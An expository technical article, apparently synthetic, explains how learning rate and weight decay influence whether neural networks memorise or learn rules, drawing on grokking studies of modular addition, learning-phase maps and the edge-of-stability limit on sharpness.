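# How learning rate and weight decay influence whether a neural network memorises or learns a rule

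## Background: one training set, many solutions, and two settings that may choose among them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives the right outputs on a set of examples. If the network has more weights than the examples can determine, many different settings of the weights fit the examples equally well but may give different outputs on other inputs. A memorising solution fits the training examples largely one by one and fails on examples kept out of training, while a rule-like solution fits them through shared structure that also gives correct answers on the held-out examples.

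The kind of solution a training run reaches seems to depend partly on the learning rate and the weight decay, which an engineer sets before the run starts. People often claim that large learning rates and strong weight decay both lead training toward solutions that are "flatter" and more rule-like.

### How training changes the weights

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the correct ones. Write θ for the full list of weights. The gradient g of the loss says, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction and then repeats:

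θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

The learning rate η sets how far each step goes. Full-batch gradient descent computes gₜ from all the training examples. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes gₜ from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the examples, so each step takes less computation but is noisier. An epoch is one pass through the training set, so in full-batch training an epoch is one update.

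Weight decay, with strength λ, pulls all weights toward zero as training goes on. The coupled form adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The gradient of that penalty is λθ, so the update becomes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(gₜ + λθₜ) = (1 − ηλ)θₜ − η gₜ

Before the gradient does anything, then, each update multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. The decoupled form applies this shrinkage directly and leaves the loss alone:

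θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)θₜ − η uₜ

Here uₜ is the step the optimizer computes from the gradient. For plain SGD, uₜ is gₜ, and the two forms are the same. They differ for Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. In coupled Adam, the term λθ is divided by the same estimate, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that no choice of penalty makes the coupled form match the decoupled one for optimizers of this kind. Their decoupled version of Adam is called AdamW.

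The same value of λ can mean very different amounts of decay in two papers, because two formulas are in use. Loshchilov and Hutter's formula multiplies the weights by 1 − λ at each update, while the version now in general use, written out in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (Chou, 2025), multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. Under the current convention, the defaults of PyTorch's *AdamW* are η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, which remove one part in 100,000 of each weight per update. Over T updates, a weight that receives no gradient falls to about e^(−ηλT) of its starting size, where ηλT is the accumulated decay of the run. Ten thousand updates at the PyTorch defaults give an accumulated decay of 0.1, so such a weight keeps about 90% of its size.

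### Why so many solutions fit

Experiments show that networks have room to memorise. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes image classifiers trained on images with randomly assigned labels. SGD with unchanged settings fitted the random labels perfectly, while test error on the ten-class image set CIFAR-10 rose to 90%, the same as guessing. Yet the same networks do well on new images when trained on the true labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) adds that, in most cases, the networks still fitted random data extremely well even when trained with explicit regularisers, such as weight decay, which are meant to restrain overfitting. So some settings of the weights memorise the training data, even when training does not reach them.

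A model with two weights shows how many solutions can fit the same training set. Suppose the model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and its only training example is the input (1, 1) with the answer 2. Every pair with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits this example exactly, and those pairs form a line. On the new input (1, 0), the output is w₁, which can be any number. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved a general version of this result. With n weights, d examples and one output number per example, the zero-loss solutions, where they exist, generically form a smooth surface of n − d dimensions, because each example imposes one equation and removes one dimension. Classification constrains the weights even less if the only requirement is perfect accuracy, because the right answer only needs to score higher than the others.

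In *Don't Stop Me Yet*, Jacobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) fitted a network to seven points and moved along its surface of solutions. The resulting curves all pass through the seven points but take different paths between those points.

Cooper also gives a simple method for memorising any data set. It projects all the inputs onto a line on which no two coincide, and sorts them. It then gives each example its own hidden unit, with a threshold just below that example's position, so that the unit responds to that example and all later ones. Working along the line, it sets the first unit's output weight to get the first example right, the second unit's to correct any remaining error on the second example, and so on. The method doesn't rely on any pattern in the data, so it works even if the labels are pure noise.

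### The test case: addition modulo a prime

A task whose rule is known exactly makes it easier to tell which kind of solution a network has found. The usual choice is addition modulo a prime P. This is clock arithmetic, which means adding two numbers from 0 to P − 1 and subtracting P if the total is P or more. With P = 113, the sum of 100 and 50 is 37.

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) introduced the set-up with this and similar operations. The network sees part of the operation table and must fill in the rest. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 37 comes after 36. For P = 113 the table has 12,769 entries. The common 30% split, used in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), gives about 3,830 entries for training and 8,939 for testing.

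One way to fit the 3,830 entries is to store each answer separately in a lookup table. The table contains no information about the remaining entries, where a guess is right about once in 113 tries.

The other way is the one that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found when they took apart a small trained transformer (the type of network behind current language models). Picture the numbers 0 to 112 at even distances round a circle. The network turns a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents that angle by its cosine and sine. It does the same with b. Ordinary trigonometric identities then add the two angles:

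cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so the subtraction of 113 takes care of itself. Finally the network scores every candidate answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This equals 1, its maximum, exactly when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answer would get cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, which is only slightly below 1. The network Nanda and colleagues examined used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. The five waves peak together at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

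Nanda and colleagues found good evidence that the network really computes this. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies and improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies.

Later work found the same method in other networks and tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it in an image generator that does modular arithmetic on pictures of numbers. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that transformers do modular multiplication by turning it into addition. This works because every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, and multiplying powers of that number adds their exponents.

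A network can learn the rule in more than one way, and it can memorise and follow the rule at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that researchers call the method above the "clock", have found a variant they named the "pizza", and have seen networks run several methods in parallel. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on half of a modular addition table after corrupting 35% of the training answers. Without regularisation, the networks reproduced the wrong answers and still got nearly all the held-out sums right. Units with regular, wave-like weights encoded the rule, and the remaining units encoded the corrupted entries. Pruning the irregular units lowered accuracy on the corrupted entries but left test accuracy high. You therefore cannot tell from test accuracy alone how much a network has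 memorised alongside the rule.

### Grokking

Modular arithmetic also became popular because networks trained on it often memorise first and generalise much later, a pattern Power and colleagues named grokking. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97 with half of the table for training, accuracy on the training half was close to perfect within 1,000 updates. Accuracy on the other half barely improved before 100,000 updates and took nearly a million to catch up. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, later induced the same delay on images, language and molecules.

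Both settings enter the story here. Power and colleagues compared training methods on the task of composing rearrangements of five objects, and weight decay helped the most: it more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most other interventions. The learning rate had to lie within a window of about one order of magnitude for generalisation to happen at all. Some tasks defeated every setting they tried. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 the networks only memorised, even with 95% of the table in hand. (Sorting such outcomes by hyperparameter setting led Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, to a map with four learning phases.)

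These early papers are less clear about how necessary weight decay is. Nanda and colleagues trained with full-batch AdamW at η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a hundred times PyTorch's default decay, and their networks generalised after around 10,000 epochs. By then the accumulated decay was 10, enough to shrink a weight that received no gradient to about 1/22,000 of its size. They saw no grokking without regularisation. However, the million-update division run grokked using Adam with no weight decay, although it would still have looked like a memoriser at 40,000 updates, the length of Nanda and colleagues' main run.

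### Flat and sharp

Suppose that near the best value x* of a single weight x, the loss is a parabola, ½a(x − x*)². The number a is the curvature, the second derivative of the loss. Moving x away from x* by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005a. If a = 2, the loss rises by 0.01, which hardly matters, and the minimum is called flat. If a = 200, it rises by 1, which may ruin the fit, and the minimum is called sharp.

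With many weights the curvature depends on direction, and a table of second derivatives, the Hessian H, takes the place of a. Its entries are Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ, where L is the loss. For a small displacement δ away from a minimum θ*,

L(θ* + δ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ δᵀHδ

The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions along which the loss surface behaves like separate parabolas, and the eigenvalues are the curvatures of those parabolas. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) made this definition standard in work on learning rates, and *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) also uses it. On Cooper's surface of solutions, the Hessian typically has d positive eigenvalues and n − d that are zero.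 These solutions are therefore flat in most directions and differ in how sharply the loss curves in the remaining d.

The link between flatness and generalisation goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Flat Minima* (1997), which developed an idea from their 1994 conference paper. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. Their argument is based on how many binary digits are needed to describe the network. A weight between −1 and 1 needs about two digits if it can be off by a quarter, but about ten if it can be off by only a thousandth. A network at a flat minimum therefore has a short description, and by the minimum description length principle it should overfit less.

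They also built an algorithm that searches for flatness directly. In one test, the network had to learn from 200 noisy points to tell whether a point's horizontal coordinate was above zero. The search left only one of the 20 hidden units in use and cut off the irrelevant vertical coordinate. Ten networks trained this way came within 0.25 percentage points of the lowest possible error rate, while ten conventionally trained ones missed it by 1.1 to 1.4 points. The solution was both flat and rule-like, but the algorithm was designed to seek flatness, and the experiment did not test whether a large learning rate would have the same effect. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, still describe the connection between flatness and generalisation as a heuristic.

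### The claim in four premises

The claim that large learning rates and strong weight decay favour rule-like solutions combines four premises:

1. Large steps exclude sharp solutions. Gradient descent cannot settle in a valley too steep for its step size (in the simplest case the limit on sharpness is 2/η), so a larger η puts more of the sharp solutions out of reach.
2. Flatter solutions are more often rule-like. Among the weights that fit the training data, those with low sharpness tend to be the ones that also get held-out examples right.
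3. Weight decay favours rule-like solutions because they need less weight. A lookup table has to pay for every entry it stores, whereas five rotations serve the whole addition table.
4. Comparisons between runs show selection. When a run with a large η or λ generalises and another does not, the setting changed which solution training arrives at, and the difference does not come from faster training or from failed runs.

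The argument about learning rates depends on both the premise about large steps and the premise about flatness. Cohen and colleagues, who did much to establish how step size limits sharpness, say they do not claim any connection between sharpness and generalisation. The argument about weight decay does not need the premise about flatness. It rests on the idea in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) that a memorising part and a generalising part of the network compete, and that weight decay favours whichever produces the same output with smaller weights. A flat minimum can also have large weights. The single surviving unit in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's experiment had an incoming weight of 30 or −30, which weight decay would have pushed strongly towards zero.

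Both arguments depend on fair comparisons, and grokking can make comparisons misleading. One of Nanda and colleagues' runs counts as memorising if it is stopped at 5,000 epochs, but by 15,000 it has learned the rule. If a larger learning rate only makes this change happen sooner, an experimenter who stops every run at 10,000 epochs will mistake two stages of one kind of solution for two different kinds. Discarding runs that diverge causes a different error, because large learning rates produce more of them and the remaining runs may make the setting look better than it is.

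## The phases of learning, mapped by learning rate and weight decay

Since a run can memorise first and generalise later, anyone who sorts runs into memorisers and generalisers has to choose a stopping time. Liu and colleagues chose 100,000 steps, or updates. For each run they recorded when accuracy reached 90% on the training examples and when it reached 90% on the held-out examples, which they call the validation set. These two times place a run in one of four learning phases:

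| Phase | Criterion | An invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Both accuracies pass 90% within 100,000 steps, less than 1,000 steps apart | Training passes at step 800, validation at step 1,500 |
| Grokking | Both pass within 100,000 steps, at least 1,000 steps apart | Training passes at step 800, validation at step 40,000 |
| Memorisation | Only training accuracy passes | Training passes at step 800; validation is at 12% at step 100,000 |
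| Confusion | Neither passes | Training is still at 35% at step 100,000 |

Comprehension and grokking both produce a network that gets held-out examples right, and differ only in how long this takes after the network has fit the training data. The names describe only accuracy, so a network in the comprehension phase may still do some memorising.

### Which part of the network learns faster

Liu and colleagues mapped the phases by training networks at many combinations of settings. Most of their maps come from a toy model made of embeddings and a decoder. The embeddings are trainable numbers that stand for the input symbols, and the decoder has to produce the answer from the sum of two embeddings. The main task was ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, with a single number for each embedding. Training used 45 of the 55 possible pairs, and validation used the other 10.

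This model, too, can fit its training set by learning the rule or by memorising the examples. If training spaces the ten embeddings evenly along a line, in order, then 5 + 9 and 6 + 8 give the decoder the same input, so a decoder that has learned the answer to 6 + 8 also gets 5 + 9 right. If the embeddings stay at random positions, the decoder can still learn a separate output for each training pair, but that doesn't help it with new pairs.

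The embeddings and the decoder had separate learning rates, and the outcome depended on how the two compared. With a fast decoder and slow embeddings, the network memorised. With a very slow decoder and fast embeddings, it generalised, but only after a long time. For comprehension, the embeddings had to learn faster than the decoder, though not too much faster. Liu and colleagues then fixed the embeddings' learning rate at 0.001 and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. When the decoder was fast, the network memorised if the decoder's weight decay was weak and ended in confusion if the weight decay was strong. Grokking occurred at settings between those that produced comprehension and those that produced memorisation.

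So in this model, a higher learning rate for the embeddings can favour rules, but a higher learning rate for the decoder does not. Most experiments use one learning rate for the whole network. Raising it speeds up both parts without changing their relative speed, so these maps don't show whether that would favour rules or memorisation.

The results also don't support the idea that noisy training favours rules. When the decoder learned slowly, large batches led to comprehension, while smaller, noisier batches led to grokking. Starting from smaller embeddings helped, but weight decay on the embeddings made little difference.

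Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a transformer on addition modulo 53. They used embeddings of 256 numbers, trained these with a learning rate of 0.001 and no weight decay, and again varied the decoder's settings. This time, some weight decay on the decoder sped up generalisation considerably, unlike in the toy model. They suspect the much larger embeddings explain the difference, but did not test this. With strong dropout, which switches off random units during training, the transformer generalised in under 1,000 steps, which eliminated grokking.

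Their last map is for MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. To get any grokking, they cut the training set from 50,000 images to 1,000 and started from unusually large weights. They lowered the validation accuracy threshold to 60%, so a network in the comprehension phase could misread up to four digits in ten. A plain feed-forward network has no obvious decoder, so they treated the last layer as one and varied its learning rate relative to that of the other layers.

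Memorisation appeared at weak weight decay both on this map and in the toy model, but here the last layer was slow, whereas in the toy model the decoder was fast. The two networks are too different for these results to contradict each other, but they do mean that "a fast decoder memorises" is not a general rule.

### How much sooner generalisation comes

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) uses one learning rate for the whole network and measures how strongly each setting affects the time to generalise. Kataria trained feed-forward networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The 384 configurations combined the two tasks with three widths, four training fractions, four learning rates from 0.001 to 0.03 and four weight decays from 0.1 to 3. Each run had up to 150,000 steps of full-batch AdamW. Training diverged in 28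 runs, which had high learning rates and weak weight decay. Of the other 356 runs, 297 reached 95% test accuracy.

For those 297 runs, Kataria fitted the number of steps to generalisation, T, as a product of powers:

T ∝ H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64)

Here H is the width of the network and D is the fraction of the table used for training. Doubling a setting multiplies T by 2 raised to that setting's exponent. Doubling the learning rate therefore cuts the time to 71% of what it was, doubling the weight decay cuts it to 64%, and doubling both cuts it to 45%. Doubling the training data cuts it to 24%, while doubling the width only cuts it to 83%. Matching the effect of twice the data would take about 9 times the weight decay or 17 times the learning rate, far higher than many networks could train with.

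The fit accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of T, and 82% when interactions between the settings are added, so the effects are not really constant. According to the fitted interactions, weight decay matters less when there is more training data. The interaction between data and learning rate has the same sign, so the learning rate should also matter less with more data, but Kataria describes the opposite.

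*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) found steeper effects. Across 293 runs, the delay between memorising and generalising was inversely proportional to both learning rate and weight decay, so doubling either one would halve the delay. Kataria measured something different, counting from the start of training rather than from memorisation. Kataria's main fit also leaves out the 59 runs that had not generalised by step 150,000. Many of these had weak weight decay, so leaving them out probably makes weight decay look less important than it is. A second model that included them gave effects in the same direction.

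Kataria also reports a boundary near λ = 1. Nearly all runs at or above this value generalised, compared with fewer than 60% at λ = 0.1. In the paper's repeat runs, one configuration with λ = 0.1 generalised with every random seed, after about 13,000 steps on average. This contradicts the paper's claim that generalisation below the boundary is suppressed "regardless of training duration".

### Too little weight decay, and too much

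Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, tested a wider range of weight decays. They trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 97 and required 99% accuracy on both training and test examples. These are their results for a four-layer feed-forward network trained by SGD with a learning rate of 0.03. The last column, which multiplies weight decay by delay, is not in their paper.

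| Weight decay λ | Runs that generalised | Mean delay after fitting the training set (steps) | λ × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | More than the 400,000-step limit | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | Did not fit the training set in 60,000 steps | – |
| 0.005 | 0 of 3 | Did not fit the training set in 60,000 steps | – |

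Manir and Rupa describe this as a narrow "Goldilocks" range, with failure on both sides. Doubling the best weight decay stopped the network from fitting even its training examples. Reducing weight decay had a more gradual effect. The product in the last column hardly changes, so halving weight decay roughly doubles the delay. If that pattern continued, the runs at λ = 0.00001 would need around two million steps to generalise, so their results at 400,000 steps can't show whether they would have generalised later.

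The range was also much wider for a transformer trained with AdamW. All three runs generalised at every weight decay tested from 0.1 up to the maximum of 5, but none did at 0.01.

Weight decay can also make other settings look more important than they are. Manir and Rupa found that two-layer networks usually generalised while four-layer ones failed in all five runs, and at first suggested that the deeper networks were stuck in a memorising solution. After a later experiment with the same settings, they concluded that weight decay had kept the network from memorising at all, which Liu and colleagues' criteria would class as confusion rather than memorisation. A wider four-layer network with a quarter of the weight decay and three times the learning rate generalised in all five runs.

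Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, found the same two kinds of failure in small transformers trained on half of the table for addition modulo 97. A curve fitted to 210 runs puts the lower boundary at λ = 0.0158, where about half of the runs should generalise. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 2, about 90% or more of the runs generalised, and the time they took fell from 1,090 epochs to 83 as λ increased. At λ = 10 the runs failed, and all the network's attention heads produced identical patterns. These heads control how much each position in the input draws on the others. Verma calls this regime "collapse".

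The lower boundary depends heavily on the type of network. With 10,000 epochs of training, it was 0.051 for a feed-forward network and 0.037 for an LSTM, an older design that reads its input one item at a time. A weight decay of 0.03 would therefore fall in the "generalisation" region for Verma's transformers and in the "memorisation" region for the feed-forward network.

Verma also found that generalisation doesn't always last. Of 20 transformers trained for 20,000 epochs, four generalised and then lost it: none of the five at λ = 0.1, one at 0.5, two at 1 and one at 2. In one run at λ = 1 that Verma followed in detail, test accuracy ended at 46%. With five runs per setting, it is hard to tell whether stronger weight decay makes this loss more likely. Such a run would still count as a success if the only criterion were that accuracy passed 90% at some point.

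### What a boundary on the map can mean

A run's phase depends on what it has learned by a fixed training cutoff, so a boundary on the map may separate two kinds of solution or only faster runs from slower ones.

The deadline can determine whether a run counts as memorisation. Manir and Rupa trained five two-layer networks that differed only in their random seed. Three generalised between steps 22,000 and 34,000, one at step 212,000, and one not at all within 400,000 steps. Under Liu and colleagues' limit of 100,000 steps, the run that generalised at step 212,000 would have counted as memorisation. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) calls weight decay a "phase parameter", and reports that networks with λ = 0.1 generalised after about 98,000 steps when they learned two tasks at once and after about 152,000 when they learned three. The same limit would put the two-task and three-task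 networks in different phases. Without weight decay, the networks in that study never generalised, although Power and colleagues' division run did.

Verma gives a formula for a boundary that comes purely from speed. Suppose that weight decay shrinks the weights from their starting size towards a final size, and that after t steps the remaining distance has fallen by a factor of e^(−ηκλt). The constant κ, which Verma estimates from a training run, allows for the weights shrinking faster than weight decay alone would make them. If the network generalises once it has covered a fraction p of the distance, the weakest weight decay that gets it there by a deadline T_max is

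λ_c = −ln(1 − p) / (η κ T_max)

With η = 0.001, κ = 18.6, T_max = 20,000 and p = 0.99, this gives 0.0124, which is within the margin of error of the measured 0.0158. The agreement is not very strong evidence. Choosing p = 0.9 would have given 0.0062, and only three of the five runs from which Verma estimated κ lead to a value within the margin. But the formula shows what to expect if the boundary is only a matter of speed: doubling either the training time or the learning rate should halve the weight decay at which it lies. (The theory of Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, which they tested on an 84 × 90 grid of learning rates and weight decays, also has the number of updates in its formula for this boundary.)

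There could also be a real change of destination. Training with weight decay roughly minimises L + λΩ, where L is the training loss and Ω measures the size of the weights. Say that the memorising solution has a training loss of ℓ_M and a size of ω_M, and the rule-like one has a loss of ℓ_G and a smaller size of ω_G. As Verma shows, the rule-like solution has the lower total if

λ > (ℓ_G − ℓ_M) / (ω_M − ω_G)

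If memorising gives a training loss 0.001 lower but needs weights 0.5 larger, the threshold weight decay is 0.002. Below that, memorising is the better solution however long training lasts. If the two solutions fit the training set equally well, the threshold is zero and any weight decay makes the rule the better solution. A boundary at some positive λ must then come from runs that are slow or stuck. Whether memorising is actually the better solution on the weak-decay side of these maps depends on small differences in training loss, which the phase labels leave out.

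Strong weight decay is much more likely than weak weight decay to change which solution training reaches. Once λ is large enough, the penalty on the weights outweighs any improvement in fit, and the best available solution has weights close to zero. Even so, Manir and Rupa recorded a failure whenever a network had not fit the training set within 60,000 steps, so some of those networks may only have been slow to learn.

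Manir and Rupa also found some evidence that runs can reach similar solutions at different speeds. They compared two activation functions, the nonlinear functions that a network's units apply to their inputs: ReLU and the smoother GELU. At the same weight decay, the delay was 54,000 steps with GELU and 180,000 with ReLU. Yet the average size of the weights when the networks generalised was nearly the same, at 0.0236 with GELU and 0.0219 with ReLU. In another pair of runs, the five strongest frequencies made up 75% of the embeddings' signal in the GELU network and 76% in the ReLU network, although the ReLU network took three times as long. A deadline of 100,000 steps would have put the first pair on opposite sides of a phase boundary. These are single runs, and they differ in activation function rather than learning rate, so they show only that a boundary can arise this way.

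A run's label also depends on the criteria researchers use. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, use the same four names but require 95% accuracy at the end of training. They count a run as comprehension if validation accuracy is at least 50% when training accuracy reaches 95%. For example, a run's training accuracy might pass 90% at step 2,500 and 95% at step 3,000, when its validation accuracy is 60%. If validation accuracy reaches 90% at step 6,000 and later reaches 95%, the run is grokking by Liu and colleagues' criteria but comprehension by Tian and colleagues'.

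Each map applies only to the data used to make it. For addition modulo 97, Tian and colleagues found settings that reliably led to grokking when they split the addition table in half at random. They then changed the split so that sums that differ only in order, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, were always in the same half. Validation accuracy stayed low in all ten repetitions, although the number of training examples and all other settings were unchanged. A random half of the table includes about three quarters of the distinct pairs in at least one order, while a half under the new split includes only half of them. When they added data, the memorisation region disappeared from their maps.

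### Phases in training and phases in physics

The word "phase" and this kind of map both come from physics. A phase diagram of water shows the temperatures and pressures at which water is ice, liquid or vapour. These are equilibrium states, so the diagram doesn't depend on time, whereas a map of learning phases depends on how long the network is trained. Verma uses much of the vocabulary of physics but says that the regimes are empirical and that the paper derives no thermodynamic theory of training.

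A sharp boundary does not establish a phase transition, either. Strictly speaking, a transition is a break that appears only in an infinitely large system. In a finite system the change is always somewhat rounded, so physicists compare systems of different sizes. If the transition is real, the change becomes steeper as the system grows, the curves for different sizes cross at about the same point, and the fluctuations near that point keep growing.

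Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this test to modular addition, using the prime p as the system size. They tracked the change by measuring how far a network's internal activity on held-out examples was concentrated in its five main directions of variation. They trained networks for 13 primes and 10 training fractions, with 50 seeds for each combination. The change became steeper for larger primes, and the curves crossed when the training set was about 39% of the table. In a follow-up with primes up to 397, the curves crossed at about 42%. The growth of the fluctuations also fitted a transition better than a smooth change. Bi and colleagues could not determine whether the transition is abrupt, like freezing, or continuous.

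This is good evidence for a transition as the amount of training data changes, but not as the learning rate or weight decay changes, because Bi and colleagues kept those fixed at 0.0005 and 1. Kataria's claim of a "sharp phase boundary" in weight decay is based on four values of λ, each about three times the last, and one prime for each task.

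## Why large steps rule out sharp minima

The maps of learning phases show what happens at each learning rate, but not why the learning rate should affect which solution a network reaches. The most common explanation is the first premise of the claim, that large steps rule out sharp solutions. It starts from a limit on step size that is easy to derive for a parabola.

### The stability limit

Suppose the loss for a single weight x is ½h(x − x*)², where x* is the best value and h is the curvature. The gradient is h(x − x*), so one step of gradient descent gives

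xₜ₊₁ − x* = (1 − ηh)(xₜ − x*)

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηh. With a learning rate of 0.1, the result depends on the curvature like this:

| Curvature h | Multiplier 1 − ηh | What happens to the error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | It halves with every step |
| 15 | −0.5 | The weight overshoots x*, but the error still halves |
| 20 | −1 | The weight jumps back and forth at the same distance forever |
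| 21 | −1.1 | The weight overshoots by 10% more each time |

The error shrinks only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which for positive curvature means h < 2/η. Just above the limit, the error grows slowly at first. With h = 21, an error of 0.01 takes about 50 steps to reach 1.

With many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. Cohen and colleagues give an example with curvatures of 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the limit is 22.2, and gradient descent converges in both directions. At η = 0.11 the limit is 18.2, so the error in the steep direction grows by a fifth with every step, while the error in the shallow direction shrinks. Gradient descent is unstable if the curvature in any direction exceeds the limit, so stability depends on the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness.

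Close to a typical minimum, the loss of a neural network is approximately a parabola. If the sharpness there is above 2/η, a run that comes close to the minimum will move away again, unless it happens to land exactly at the minimum along the steep directions. Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025), in *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, state the result the other way round: if gradient descent converges, it does so, in regular cases, at a point where the sharpness is below 2/η.

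The exact limit depends on the optimizer. Momentum carries part of the previous step over into the next. With the common momentum setting of 0.9, Polyak momentum raises the limit to 3.8/η and Nesterov momentum lowers it to about 1.36/η, according to Cohen and colleagues' formulas.

The limit only shows where gradient descent cannot settle. A parabola has the same curvature everywhere, so a run with too large a learning rate has no flatter region to move to and diverges.

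### A network with two weights

Things can go differently when the loss has flatter minima as well as sharp ones. Take a network that multiplies its input by x and then multiplies the result by y. Its only training example is the input 1 with the answer 1, so the loss is

L = ½(xy − 1)²

Every pair with y = 1/x fits the example exactly. At these points, the second derivative is y² with respect to x and x² with respect to y, and the mixed derivative is 1. The Hessian therefore has eigenvalues 0 and x² + 1/x². The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve of minima, and the other is the sharpness.

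The flattest minima are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the sharpness is 2. At (3, 1/3) it is 9.1, and at (10, 1/10) it is about 100. A learning rate of 0.4 limits the sharpness to 5, so gradient descent can only settle at minima where |x| is between about 0.46 and 2.19. Lowering the learning rate to 0.1 raises the limit to 20 and widens the range to between about 0.22 and 4.47.

Here is what happens to a run with η = 0.4 that starts very close to the minimum at (3, 1/3), which is too sharp for it:

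| Step | x | y | xy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.34 | 1.02 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 3.01 | 0.65 | 1.96 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 2.27 | 2.15 | 4.89 | 7.56 |
| 7 | −1.08 | −1.38 | 1.49 | 0.12 |
| 10 | −0.84 | −1.19 | 1.00 | Below 0.00001 |

The loss rises by a factor of more than 30,000, the weights jump to the other branch of the curve, and the run settles at a minimum with a sharpness of 2.1. With η = 0.1, a run from the same starting point settles almost exactly where it began, at a sharpness of 9.1.

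Large steps reach a flatter minimum because they make the weights more equal in size. Each update multiplies x² − y² by 1 − η²(xy − 1)². With very small steps, this factor is practically 1, so the difference between the squares barely changes. With large steps and a large error, the difference can shrink quickly. In this run, x² − y² fell from 8.9 to about 0.7 in size. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same effect with a target product of 5.

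However, the flattening didn't change any predictions. The network outputs xyz for any input z, and xy is 1 at all of these minima, so the large learning rate ruled out some weight settings without ruling out any function.

If η is above 1, even the flattest minima are too sharp for training to settle in. Ghosh and colleagues proved that a run need not diverge even then. In this example, their result covers learning rates between 1 and about 1.41 and runs that start from small, unequal weights. The two weights move closer to being equal and continue to oscillate around the flattest minimum, without ever fitting the example exactly.

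### Training drives the sharpness up to the limit

In the two-weight network, the limit mattered only because the run started at a point that was too sharp. In many larger networks, training raises the sharpness until it reaches the limit. Cohen and colleagues named this rise progressive sharpening.

They trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, using full-batch gradient descent and squared error. In one run, the learning rate of 2/600 was low enough that the sharpness never reached the limit of 600, though it rose almost continuously. When they trained VGG, a larger image classifier, with extremely small steps, the sharpness climbed from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

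With η = 0.01, the sharpness of the smaller network rose to the limit of 200. The weights then began to bounce back and forth along the steepest direction, a little further each time, as they would on a parabola. After about 215 steps, the bouncing was strong enough to make the training loss jump. But the run didn't diverge. It stayed at the edge of stability for the rest of training, meaning that the sharpness remained at or just above 200 while the loss fell overall, with brief rises.

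In another run, Cohen and colleagues trained the network at η = 2/200 until it reached the edge of stability, then cut the learning rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit of 300, so the learning rate had been holding it down.

Large learning rates can therefore lead to flatter solutions by limiting how far sharpness rises, without actively reducing it. The experiment also suggests that lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, as people often do, may let sharpness rise again, because a lower learning rate raises the limit.

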